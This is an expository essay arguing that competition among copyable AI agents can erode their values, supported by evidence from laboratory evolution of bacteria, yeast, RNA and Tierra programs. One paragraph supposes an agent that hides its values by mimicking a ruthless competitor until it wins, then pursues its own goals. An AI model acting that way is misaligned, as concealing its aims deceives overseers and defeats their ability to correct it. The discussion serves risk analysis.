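# Laboratory evolution and the erosion of values among competing, copyable AI agents

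## The argument that competition erodes values, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for people with some independence. Anyone who has the program's files can copy it, and the copies can compete for the same customers, money and computing power. Value erosion is the loss of values from a population of such agents, either because agents without those values spread faster or because nothing removes damaged versions. Philosophers raised this worry first, and it was later taken up in AI governance, the study of how societies should steer the development of AI. The reasoning behind it comes from evolutionary biology. Biologists have run this kind of competition in the laboratory with bacteria, yeast and strands of RNA, and other researchers have run it with robots and self-copying programs. Their experiments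 show which traits disappear, how quickly, and what preserves the others.

### The argument in steps

People copy AI agents, and agents may come to copy themselves. The copies vary, because owners adjust them or because they change with use. Computing power, money and users are limited, so not every copy can keep running. Some variants get more of these resources and leave more copies. A value that makes its holders worse at getting these resources, with no offsetting benefit, then becomes rare, even if nobody objects to it or decides to remove it.

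The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. These conditions do not require genes or exact copying. An agent that learns from another's output, or inherits its training data, will resemble it to some degree. AI agents can therefore meet all three conditions, although a theory of blind selection fits less well when engineers deliberately choose what to build and copy.

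An early version of the argument concerned uploads, human minds that run as software. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what would happen if uploads could copy themselves freely. A copied mind needs no childhood, so the population could double in days or less, and no economy grows that fast. Average income would fall towards subsistence, and uploads that spent resources on anything except work and copying would fall behind those that didn't. Bostrom described two possible outcomes. In one, uploads buy more and more of their mental functions from specialised modules, starting with arithmetic and eventually including decisions about their own lives, until the economy is full of intricate machinery and nobody in it is conscious. In the other, the workers stay conscious but give up humour, love, art and play for endless repetitive labour.

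Bostrom calls minds that keep consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic agents", and he distinguishes two ways competitors might beat them. The eudaemonic agents might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the competitors would use up matter and energy that could have served better ends. The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments, which often report shares, because a type can fall from half of a growing culture to a hundredth of it while its absolute numbers rise.

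Some apparently useless traits evolve because they are signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail, for example, is a reliable sign of health because it is a burden to grow and carry. Bostrom doubts that play, art or even consciousness would survive among advanced agents in the same way, and his reasons carry over well to software. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which agents that reproduce by copying don't need. Display is also unnecessary when an auditor can inspect an agent directly, much as lenders prefer bank statements to expensive watches. And a signal can be hard to fake without being worth having in itself. Bostrom's example is the potlatch of the Kwakiutl, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

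Bostrom argues against the confidence that evolution tends towards good outcomes. His argument requires only that the two bad endings are possible and that no strong evidence rules them out, and he does not predict either one. How likely they are is an empirical question that depends on how much particular values reduce an agent's ability to compete.

The term "value erosion" comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) generalised the familiar worry that developers in a race will cut corners on safety. He argued that wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice the value. His contemporary examples are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, he wrote, competition could lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AIs that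 lock in bad values. Dafoe's version is broader than the evolutionary one because a decision maker can knowingly give up a value under pressure, without any agent being copied or replaced. Bostrom also allows that agents that foresee defeat may abandon activities that put them at a competitive disadvantage before any rival overtakes them.

One objection is that competition often rewards values. Parents pay more for a safe car seat, so manufacturers advertise safety. This is correct, and it limits the argument to values that no customer, partner or regulator rewards. Another objection is that welfare has so far risen alongside technology and rivalry between states. Dafoe (2022) replied that the neolithic revolution brought no obvious improvement in people's lives, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour more productive, so states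 and firms needed educated and cooperative citizens. AI that replaces labour could remove that need. The trend might therefore not continue, though this does not show that it will reverse.

A subtler objection is that a sophisticated agent could foresee the problem, behave exactly like a ruthless competitor until the contest ended, and then use what it won to pursue its values. But it would have to make sure that its copies and successors still held those values, and checking takes resources. An agent content with any successor that gains power doesn't need to check. How much this matters depends on how easily an agent can copy itself without error, and on exactly what gets copied.

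### What counts as a copy, and what counts as a value

A language-model agent has at least three parts that its copies can inherit. The weights are the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds in general. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer or customer places ahead of the agent's work. The memory is whatever the agent has stored from earlier tasks. A copy may inherit all three or only some. A firm that keeps the weights and rewrites the prompt has made a variant, and competition between prompts can change how a population of agents behaves without changing the weights. A lineage is all the agents that descend by copying from one ancestor, and anyone who describes one has to specify which parts the descendants share.

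In this argument, a value is a disposition that shapes what an agent does and that its copies inherit. A value in this sense does not require feelings or beliefs, and it can be held in a sentence in a prompt or in a tendency that training has spread over billions of weights. The definition leaves out much of what people mean by the word because it is deliberately minimal, so that a bacterium's trait can stand in for an agent's value.

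Values in this sense are exposed to competition in different ways, each with a counterpart in laboratory evolution. Some are never exercised. An agent disposed to refuse help with a weapon may work for years without being asked for it. The biological parallel is an unused function, such as the ability to digest a sugar that is absent from the flask. Other values benefit someone else, as when an agent publishes a fix that its rivals can also use. Microbes do something similar when they release an enzyme that feeds their neighbours, which biologists study as cooperation. A value may also inform others to its holder's disadvantage. An agent that reports its own mistakes, for example, resembles an organism that sends a signal. The same disposition can move between these categories. Honesty is an unused function while nothing tempts the agent to lie, but it becomes a disadvantageous signal once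 a customer penalises bad news.

### Three routes of loss

A value can disappear through direct cost, which means that holding it uses resources. For example, an agent that checks its work for harm to third parties uses more computation on every task than a variant that skips the check.

In antagonistic pleiotropy, which is less obvious, a change spreads because it helps in the current environment, but it damages another trait as a side effect. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing* reports a clear case in yeast grown in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant supply of nutrients. The successful mutants had lost much of their sensitivity to the environment. When the experimenters starved three single mutants that had done well in the chemostat, all three did worse than before. An AI developer might similarly tune an agent for speed and unintentionally weaken its caution.

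The remaining route, mutation accumulation, does not require that losing a trait bring any advantage. If the trait no longer affects fitness, a copy with a damaged version does as well as any other, and damage builds up by chance. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* gives this process and antagonistic pleiotropy as the two candidate explanations for why bacteria lose resistance to an antibiotic they never encounter. Biologists often count direct cost as a kind of antagonistic pleiotropy, since a mutation that removes a useless function that uses resources helps now but would hurt if the function were needed again. For AI agents, it is useful to separate direct costs from side effects because a subsidy can offset a direct cost, while a side effect has to be noticed before it can be remedied.

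According to *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, a paper on how microbes come to live inside other cells, selection on a trade-off should cause a trait to be lost rapidly, with mutations arriving in a fairly predictable order. Decay by chance should be slow and gradual. If separate populations quickly lose the same trait, selection is therefore the more likely cause.

Evidence from animals also suggests that a trait evolves very differently depending on whether it has become useless or harmful. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) calls the first case relaxed selection and the second reversed selection. In arthropods that have given up sex, female sexual traits appear to shrink more than male ones, probably because the traits still reduce females' fitness, while males are too rare for theirs to matter.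 Behaviour can last especially long. Some California ground squirrels have kept behavioural defences against snakes through 70,000 to 300,000 years without snakes, though their resistance to venom has declined. Rayner and colleagues suggest that a behaviour which appears only in the right circumstances does little harm the rest of the time, though they note that nobody has yet tested quantitatively whether behaviours generally outlast body parts. If their explanation is right, a value that an agent never has occasion to act on could survive for a long time, provided that its copies inherit it intact.

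Copying errors are easier to prevent in software than in organisms. Bostrom notes that an upload could verify several times that a copy is identical to the original before running it, which would almost entirely prevent erosion through accumulated mutations. But new variants also come from recombined modules, upgrades and learning, which a check for copying errors would not catch.

### How fast a costly value declines

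The selection coefficient, written s, is the fraction by which one type's growth per generation falls short of another's. If ordinary agents leave 100 copies in the time that agents with a costly value leave 99, s is 1%. LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection* gives the simplest model, which follows the numbers of two asexual types and ignores chance. In each generation the ratio of the costly type to its rival shrinks by the factor 1 − s, so that after t generations

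ratio = starting ratio × (1 − s)^t.

The ratio of a type to the rest of the population is 1 to 1 when the type makes up 50% of the population and 1 to 99 when it makes up 1%. The decline from 50% to 1% therefore takes ln 99 ÷ −ln(1 − s) generations, which is about 460 when s is 1% and about 44 when s is 10%. If a generation lasted a day, the decline would take about fifteen months when s is 1% and about six weeks when s is 10%.

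Starting at 50% leaves out the slowest part of the spread. If the variant without the value begins as one agent in a million, it needs about 1,370 generations to reach half the population at an s of 1%, and about 130 at 10%. For most of that time it would be too rare for a casual observer to notice. The speed of mutation accumulation depends on the error rate, not on any competitive disadvantage from the value, so perfect copying would prevent this kind of loss. If one copy in a thousand damages an unused value, half the population still has it intact after roughly 690 generations.

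These figures assume that s stays constant. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* defines s for continuously growing populations as the difference between the two types' growth rates, provided that the types do not interact and crowding does not affect selection. Cooperation breaks the first condition because a cheater, an individual that takes a shared good without making it, gains only while others still produce it. Its advantage therefore depends on whom it meets.

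### Hamilton's rule, and selection within and between groups

In the 1960s, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when helping behaviour can spread even though it lowers the helper's own fitness. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) states that selection favours the behaviour if rb > c, where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them.

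Kramer and Meunier illustrate the rule with individuals that interact in pairs. Each individual has 3 offspring by default. An altruist gives its partner 4 more and has 1 fewer itself, so b is 4, c is 1, and altruism should spread once r exceeds one quarter. We can see this by comparing random pairing with pairing at an r of one half, using eight pairs in which half of all individuals are altruists.

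| Pair | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per non-altruist | Number of pairs, random | Number of pairs, r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two altruists | 6 | – | 2 | 3 |
| One of each | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Two non-altruists | – | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Altruists' share of all offspring | | | 32 of 72 (44%) | 40 of 72 (56%) |

The payoffs are the same in both columns. Only the pairing differs, and it turns a decline into an increase.

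Relatedness in this rule measures how much more often partners share a version of the trait than they would by chance. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula r = (Q − Q̄) ÷ (1 − Q̄), where Q is the probability that two partners carry the same version of the trait and Q̄ is that probability for two random members of the population. In the sorted pairs, Q is 75% and Q̄ is 50%, so r is one half. A population of near-identical AI agents therefore does not automatically have high relatedness. If the agents all descend from one model, differ only in whether they help, and meet at random, r is zero. Kramer and Meunier likewise point out that, among organisms, altruism towards partners that lack the altruistic trait still loses, even if those partners are similar in every other respect.

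Hamilton's original rule makes simplifying assumptions, including that selection is weak and that genes act independently. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* describes evolving robots whose artificial genes violated both assumptions. The rule still correctly predicted when altruism would evolve.

Biologists also split this change into selection within groups and selection between groups. Selection within groups compares individuals with their own partners. Altruists always lose this comparison, because in every mixed pair above the altruist leaves only 2 of the 9 offspring. Selection between groups compares whole groups, and it favors altruists because two altruists produce 12 offspring together, a mixed pair 9, and two non-altruists 6. Pairing like with like reduces the number of mixed pairs, where altruists lose, and makes the pairs differ more from one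 another. Kramer and Meunier report that most biologists regard this account and Hamilton's as mathematically equivalent, though a growing number disagree. Both can be derived from George Price's equation, which measures evolutionary change as the covariance between a trait and fitness. The group account requires groups that do not overlap.

Selection between groups can rescue a value only if it makes a group more productive. Enzyme sharing does this, and honesty inside a team of agents might too. A love of music that adds nothing to output is selected against both within groups and between them. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion about whole states. A state that protected such values at home would fall behind rivals that did not, so selection would then act between states. He therefore argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making power and no outside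 competitors, could protect them permanently.

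## Gut bacteria kept on one sugar: how unused functions are lost

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain and fed them glucose. Their descendants are still growing in the laboratory. Lenski set up this long-term evolution experiment to study adaptation, but it also shows what happens to abilities that a population stops using.

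Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, describe how the populations are kept. Each lives in 10 millilitres of liquid in a constantly moving flask at 37 °C, and glucose is the only food Lenski intended it to have. Every day an experimenter transfers one hundredth of the culture to fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six to seven generations. There are twelve populations because the swirling machine held only twelve flasks, according to *The Forever Experiment*, an essay by a colleague who had urged Lenski to run 30 to 50. The experiment has now passed 80,000 generations.

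Researchers regularly freeze samples and can revive them years later to test evolved bacteria directly against their ancestors. By generation 20,000, the bacteria were about 70% fitter on glucose than the ancestor. Because the bacteria reproduce without sex, a mutation that spreads carries along everything else in the cell where it arose, much as the copies of a successful AI agent may inherit all of its files.

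### Why all twelve populations lost ribose

The ancestor could also live on ribose, a sugar that the flasks do not contain. Cooper's (2000) dissertation from Lenski's laboratory, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, traces how the populations lost this ability. After 500 generations, bacteria that could not use ribose had taken over seven of the twelve populations. By generation 2,000 they made up at least 97% of every population.

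Cooper suspected selection because the losses were so fast and parallel. But a few non-users also turned up among several hundred cells of the ancestor, which had not been through the experiment, so the ability might simply have been easy to lose. To test this, Cooper grew 56 cultures of the ancestor, each from about 50 cells, and found a day later that 0.05% of the cells were non-users. From this Cooper estimated that the function breaks at a rate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per cell per generation, or about once in 18,500 cells. Ordinary copying errors would occur in the ribose genes at roughly a fifteenth of that rate, and most would do no serious damage.

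The ribose genes are fragile because a mobile piece of DNA, IS150, sits directly beside them. A second copy of IS150 can land further along the chromosome, and if the two copies recombine, the DNA between them is deleted. Cooper examined 18 mutants that could not use ribose, 11 from the evolved populations and 7 that had newly arisen from the ancestor. In all 18, the deletion began exactly at the edge of IS150.

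Selection could also have favored the loss of these fragile genes, so Cooper measured whether losing them helped. The evolved bacteria carried many other mutations that would have confused the comparison, so Cooper competed the seven fresh mutants against the ancestor on glucose instead. All seven won, by an average of 1.4%. Nobody has fully explained the benefit. Every deletion removed the switch that turns the ribose genes on, which suggests that silencing them helps. The benefit did not come from copying less DNA, because short deletions helped as much as long ones.

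Neither the fragility nor the advantage was enough to explain the speed. Cooper calculated how long non-users would need to reach half of a population under three assumptions:

- With the 1.4% advantage, but starting from a single mutant cell, they would need 1,774 generations.
- With frequent mutation and no advantage, they would need 18,519 generations by Cooper's reckoning. That figure rests on a base-2 logarithm, and the usual formula for decay at a constant rate gives about 12,800.
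- With both, they would need 781 generations, because mutation supplies some 200,000 non-users on the first day and selection starts from there.

Seven populations lost the ability to use ribose even faster than this. Other mutations, each with an advantage of about 10%, were spreading at the same time. When one of them arose in a cell that could no longer use ribose, the loss spread with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. When one arose in a ribose user instead, the non-users became rarer for a while, as happened in a few populations. *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment* reports that losing ribose use gives an advantage of 1–2%, while disabling another gene, *nadR*, gives about 8%. An AI agent's values could also disappear by hitchhiking if the copy that a firm happens to improve already lacks them.

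Bacteria grown on glucose also lost the ribose genes in a separate study, *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*. But parallel loss is weaker evidence of selection than is often assumed, because it can also result from a mutation-prone site that the populations share. Researchers had to measure mutation and fitness separately to find that both causes contributed to the ribose loss.

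### The dispute over the rest of the diet

Otherwise, populations very rarely lost all ability to use a food, though partial declines seemed common. Cooper wanted to know whether the declines were side effects of adaptation to glucose (antagonistic pleiotropy) or random damage (mutation accumulation). If they were side effects, they should appear mostly early, when the bacteria are adapting fastest, and involve the same foods in most populations. Random damage should reduce the ability to use different foods in different populations.

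Cooper tested samples of the bacteria on 64 foods. The ability to use nine of them had declined in parallel by generation 2,000, and this number rose to sixteen by generation 10,000 but no further by generation 20,000. This pattern looked like antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that help in one environment do harm in another.

Three populations allowed a sharper test because, before generation 10,000, they had acquired defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. If unused functions decay through unrepaired damage, these populations should have lost far more of them than the others. If the losses are side effects of adaptation, the mutation rate should have mattered little, because these three had not become significantly fitter on glucose than the rest. Cooper found only a small difference in diet between the two groups, which could easily have been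 chance. In 2000, Cooper and Lenski published the case for antagonistic pleiotropy, the explanation that the losses are side effects of adaptation.

A parallel study of temperature in the same dissertation shows why the comparison needs care. At generation 20,000, the three high-mutation populations grew more poorly than the others at 40 to 42 °C. Frozen samples showed that they had already done so at generation 2,000, before their mutation rates rose, so the later difference was weaker evidence of mutation accumulation than it first seemed.

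The diet result also depended on how Cooper measured it. The tests used commercial plates in which each well holds a different food and a dye that responds to the cells' respiration. Leiby and Marx repeated the tests and found similar declines, but also a decline on glucose, the one food on which the bacteria had certainly improved. One population had evolved the ability to eat citrate, another ingredient of the liquid, yet it scored no better on citrate than populations that couldn't eat it. The bacteria had apparently become worse at changing the dye, whatever they were eating.

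Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, in well-mixed plates and in nearly the same liquid as the original experiment. Of 702 combinations of strain and food, 156 showed respiration but no growth. Even after they excluded contradictory cases like these, respiration accounted for only 18% of the variation in growth rates. The table groups their growth measurements by mutation rate, for foods on which the ancestor could grow.

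| Generation | Mutation rate | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 20,000 | High | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| 50,000 | Normal | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| 50,000 | High | 39 | 115 | 75% |

At generation 20,000, gains outnumbered losses in both the bacteria with high mutation rates and those with normal rates. By generation 50,000, when more populations had acquired high mutation rates, the high-mutation bacteria had become slower on three quarters of their measurements. Those with normal rates still showed more gains than losses. Leiby and Marx had chosen mostly foods on which the earlier tests found parallel declines, which should have made the losses look larger.

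The researchers also tested for accumulated protein damage by growing the bacteria at 30 °C instead of 37 °C. Random changes to a protein tend to make it less stable, but a less stable protein may still work at a lower temperature. Growth returned in 35 of the 61 cases where high-mutation bacteria had completely stopped growing at 37 °C, and in 6 of 23 such cases among the other bacteria, so many of the lost functions were apparently damaged rather than gone.

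Leiby and Marx concluded that mutation accumulation was the main cause of the narrowing diet. Their evidence is strong for populations with faulty DNA repair. The other populations showed little overall narrowing, even after 50,000 generations. In *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on their paper, Cooper (2014) accepted that the dye was a poor guide to growth and that mutation accumulation had caused the later losses, but still attributed the early losses to antagonistic pleiotropy. At the ancestor's rate of about one mutation per thousand genome copies, only a handful of neutral mutations could have spread through a population by then. Both explanations can be true if selection removed a few functions quickly and accumulated mutations removed many more later, mainly in populations with high mutation rates.

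The gains raise a different problem, because some of the supposedly unused functions may have been in use. The strongest and most widespread gain was on acetate, which the bacteria excrete. They exhaust their glucose within a few hours each day, and Leiby and Marx suggest that they then live partly on excreted compounds and the contents of dead cells. Some populations also began to grow within 48 hours on succinate and related compounds, on which the ancestor seems to need more than 100 hours. The bacteria may therefore have been selected for growth on several foods, even though Lenski supplied only glucose.

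### Antibiotics, sensing and spores

Resistance to antibiotics also declined in the same twelve populations. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports tests of 15 antibiotics on bacteria from generations 2,000 and 50,000, none of which had been exposed to an antibiotic during the experiment. The researchers measured the lowest dose that stopped growth. The evolved bacteria were consistently more susceptible than the ancestor in 180 of 360 comparisons and consistently more resistant in only 18.

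Average susceptibility to antibiotics almost doubled in the first 2,000 generations, then rose by only about another 36% over the next 48,000. Six populations had by then spent long periods with high mutation rates, but *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility* found no significant difference between them and the other six. A comparison of six with six could miss a modest effect, but if accumulated damage were the main cause, a hundredfold difference in mutation rate ought to produce a detectable difference in susceptibility. The early timing also suggests that the rise was a side effect of adaptation. So even at generation 50,000, resistance and the range of foods the bacteria could use seem to have declined for different reasons.

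This decline does not always happen, at least over shorter periods. The same paper discusses an experiment by Knöppel and colleagues, who grew 52 bacterial populations without antibiotics for 500 to 1,000 generations. Susceptibility increased in 3 of 520 comparisons, and resistance increased in 18. The two experiments differed in length, strains, growth media and drugs, any of which could explain the different results.

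Yeast can lose signalling networks, which are more complex than resistance to a drug. Kvitek and Sherlock (2013), in *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks*, followed three yeast populations in chemostats for 448 generations and found 117 mutations. More than half were in three signalling pathways that adjust growth to glucose supply or stress. Most of the mutations probably disrupted a protein, and one gene, *MTH1*, mutated independently 19 times.

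Some of these pathways restrain growth. Some mutations kept the cell's glucose transporters always on. Others disabled proteins that restrain growth when glucose is scarce, or interfered with the response that briefly halts growth when the cell's surroundings become too salty or sugary. A cell that never pauses has an advantage where food arrives steadily. Similarly, language-model agents can lose accuracy when a market prices only tokens, the units of text they process.

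When Kvitek and Sherlock starved the yeast, all 18 evolved strains they tested died faster than the original. They then tested nine mutations one at a time. Four significantly reduced survival, all in or downstream of a single pathway that promotes growth, so losing a sensor was not always harmful in itself. But the four include the three already described, whose carriers had done well in the chemostat. This is direct evidence of antagonistic pleiotropy, whereas the evidence from the *E. coli* studies was mostly indirect, based on timing and parallel losses.

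The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can form spores, which are dormant and survive harsh conditions. Making them requires many genes and is often unnecessary in laboratories, where food is plentiful. In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) transferred cultures to fresh food eleven times. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling, and the replicate cultures had similar genetic changes. The speed of the decline and the similarity of these changes suggest selection. Spores were plausibly at a disadvantage because they must germinate before they can grow, so they start late when new food arrives.

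Unused functions can also decay more slowly. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication of a Bacillus subtilis* describes earlier work in which long cultivation in rich food produced a strain that could no longer form spores and had accumulated mutations in several other functions. The bacteria in the paper's own experiment were also grown in rich food but kept the ability to form spores. In nature, related bacteria have lost sporulation many times. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* does not settle how much of that loss came from neutral mutations and how much from selection against using energy to copy unused DNA. When food is plentiful, the sporulation genes are mostly inactive, so copying them accounts for nearly all the energy they require.

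### What protects an unused function

Some functions in Lenski's populations lasted with no apparent use. The constantly moving flasks supply oxygen, so the bacteria had no need to grow without it, yet after 50,000 generations they had become better at doing so. Grant, in *Deconstructing the Correlated Nature of Ancient and Emergent Traits*, attributes this to long-standing links between growth with and without oxygen. Cooper's commentary gives a similar reason why the bacteria can still use many other foods. A bacterium living on glucose must still build every other component of its cell, and some of the reactions it uses for this also help break down other foods. Selection removes damage to these shared reactions because the bacterium needs them every day.

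Shared parts are a poor basis for prediction, however. Leiby and Marx used a model of *E. coli* metabolism to estimate how closely using each food resembles using glucose. This similarity did not predict which abilities would improve or decline. The number of DNA letters needed for a food but not for glucose did not predict the size of the losses either. Leiby and Marx suggest that the important mutations may affect gene regulation, which their model leaves out.

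A shared part can also speed up the loss of an unused function. The bacteria take in maltose, another sugar missing from the flasks, through a pore called LamB, and a virus uses the same pore to enter the cell. As some populations adapted to glucose, they made less LamB. They became resistant to a virus they had never encountered, and they lost part of their machinery for using maltose. A shared part protects an unused function only if the function still in use needs that part in working order.

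Resistance to streptomycin survived for another reason. The ancestor carried a resistance mutation that researchers had selected in the 1960s, and all twelve populations stayed fully resistant through 50,000 generations without the drug. Such mutations usually slow growth. But before Lenski's experiment began, the strain had acquired a second mutation that compensated for the slower growth, and with that mutation in place, losing resistance would have put the bacteria at a disadvantage.

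Occasional use also helps preserve a function. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) reviews experiments in which viruses that alternated between two types of host cell became fitter on both. Populations that meet only one environment more often evolve trade-offs.

The ability to use ribose had none of these protections. It was easy to break, and keeping it was a disadvantage. A one-line rule in an AI agent's system prompt could be similarly exposed, since a developer can delete it in seconds and save a little computation on every task. A disposition should be harder to lose if the work that the agent's customers pay for really depends on it.

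## RNA molecules and short programs selected for copying speed

A bacterium living on glucose still needs most of its genes, which limits how much it can lose. Researchers have also applied selection to strands of RNA and short computer programs, which are much simpler and do little except multiply. Their losses can go much further.

### Viral RNA in a test tube

The virus Qβ infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The genes carry instructions for the virus's coat and for part of its replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) mixed this RNA with purified replicase and chemical building blocks in a test tube. After 20 minutes they used about a twelfth of the mixture to start a fresh tube, and they made 74 such transfers. From the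 fourteenth transfer onward, they shortened the interval in stages to 5 minutes, which favoured the molecules that the enzyme finished copying first.

By the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83% of its length. In nature, Qβ needs genes for a coat, which gets it to its next host, and for a replicase that can copy it. In the tube, the experimenters supplied the replicase and moved the RNA themselves, so these genes no longer helped the molecule, but the enzyme still had to copy them. This is a very clear case of genes being lost because they slow copying, unlike the loss of the ribose genes in Lenski's bacteria, where having less DNA to copy made no difference.

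The final RNA was 17% as long as the original and multiplied about 15 times as fast. Its shorter length alone would have made it about six times as fast. The rest came from a 2.6-fold rise in the rate at which the enzyme assembled RNA, which Mills and colleagues took as a sign that the short molecules also interacted better with the enzyme.

The RNA lost the ability to produce a virus long before it lost most of its length. The tubes yielded no infectious RNA after the fourth transfer, when the interval was still 20 minutes, and full-length RNA was gone by the ninth. A working virus needs all its genes, so one early deletion could destroy that ability while leaving most of the molecule intact.

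Selection preserved, and even improved, what the RNA needed to be copied under the particular conditions in the tube. The surviving RNA had lost all three of the original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises, according to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. Spiegelman's group also ran transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying, and within 25 rounds the RNA had acquired three mutations and become more resistant to it.

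### Sorting RNA into temporary droplets

Nothing in Spiegelman's tubes rewarded a molecule for doing anything useful. Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016), in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, added such a reward. Their RNA contained a ribozyme, a stretch of RNA that acts as an enzyme, in this case by cutting another RNA molecule. The ribozyme did not help with copying, which Qβ replicase again performed. Shorter RNAs that had lost the ribozyme therefore multiplied faster, and the researchers called them parasites. Each round of the experiment had four steps:

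1. The researchers divided the liquid into about a million tiny water droplets in oil, with an average of about 0.4 RNA molecules per droplet at the start.
2. For three hours, the replicase copied whatever RNA each droplet contained. A green dye showed how much RNA there was, and the ribozyme's cutting released an orange glow.
3. A machine kept the droplets whose orange glow exceeded a set brightness and discarded the others.
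4. The researchers pooled the RNA from the remaining droplets, added a sample to fresh ingredients, and divided the liquid again.

The low starting number keeps most parasites apart from ribozymes. If RNA falls into droplets at random, at an average of 0.4 molecules per droplet, about two thirds of the droplets are empty and about four fifths of the rest start with a single molecule. A parasite that lands alone produces no orange glow, so the machine discards it. In a droplet that holds both types, the parasite outgrows the ribozyme, just as a non-altruist outdoes an altruist in a mixed pair. The ribozyme survives only because droplets with few parasites contribute more RNA to the next round.

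In undivided liquid, the ribozyme had vanished by round four. In droplets that were pooled without sorting, it had essentially vanished by round seven, so compartments alone only delayed the loss. With sorting, more than 86% of the droplets with copied RNA still contained working ribozymes in round nine. Sorting could also reverse an invasion. In a mixture with four parasites for every ribozyme, it raised the ribozyme's share from 19% to 92% by round three, even though this parasite replicated 1.46 times as fast as the ribozyme.

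Crowded droplets protected the ribozyme less well. In one round run at two densities, the ribozyme made up 83% of the RNA when droplets started with an average of 0.6 molecules, but 28% when they started with an average of 6.9. *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization* (Blokhuis, Lacoste and colleagues, 2018) presents a mathematical model prompted by the experiment. Compartment size is also one of the model's two key parameters, along with the parasites' relative growth.

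Sorting also changed which parasites did best. In a model fitted to the experiment, the fastest parasite, which replicated 1.60 times as fast as the ribozyme, took over the undivided liquid. With sorting, the most common parasite replicated only 1.18 times as fast. A very fast parasite overwhelms the ribozymes in its droplet, which then glows too faintly to pass sorting, while a slower one leaves enough ribozymes for the droplet to pass.

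The groups lasted only three hours and did not reproduce, so a function can survive without permanent groups. It did need a reward, though, which the experimenters supplied. A firm could similarly test the joint work of small teams of AI agents and copy agents only from teams that passed. This would protect whatever the test measured, but agents that contributed little could still spread if their teammates did well enough to pass.

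Norikazu Ichihashi's group at the University of Tokyo works with RNA that carries the gene for its own replicase. Parasites lack this gene, so a droplet that contains only parasites produces nothing, and no sorting machine is needed. In one experiment the group moved a fifth of the mixture to fresh liquid every five hours. Hosts and parasites diversified into five lineages and kept multiplying for more than 240 generations. In *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* (2026), Yukawa and colleagues then put some of this RNA into an automated reactor that diluted it more often. Over 1,600 generations, diversity fell and the RNA repeatedly died out.

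Yukawa and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity mainly to the shorter time for copying between dilutions, and the extinctions to highly competitive parasites and to hosts that had become poor at copying. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) puts more weight on the reactor's constant stirring, which spread molecules between droplets. Because the reactor changed both conditions, comparing it with the earlier experiment cannot separate their effects. More mixing also does not always favour fast copying. In an earlier reactor study, *Automated in vitro evolution of a translation-coupled RNA replication system*, a faster-copying RNA won with little mixing, and a parasite-resistant one won with a lot.

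### Tierra's parasites

Parasites also evolved among computer programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes writing an 80-instruction program that copied itself and releasing it into Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. The programs took turns using the processor. Whenever memory was about 80% full, the system deleted some of them, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. Occasional copying errors produced variation. Programs could read and run each other's code but not overwrite it.

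The ancestor found its own parts by searching for short marker patterns. A single copying error could turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. The mutant then calculated its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine and could not multiply alone. Ray explains that their search for the missing routine extended a few hundred instructions into the surrounding memory, and if they found a neighbour's routine, they ran it. These parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

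The parasites' advantage depended on how many complete programs remained. When these became scarce, most parasites found no routine to run, made errors and were deleted, after which the complete programs recovered. This cycle repeated without either type eliminating the other. Parasites also preserved variety. In a trial that began with 20 sizes of complete program, 8 sizes survived without parasites and 16 survived with them, counting the parasite's own size.

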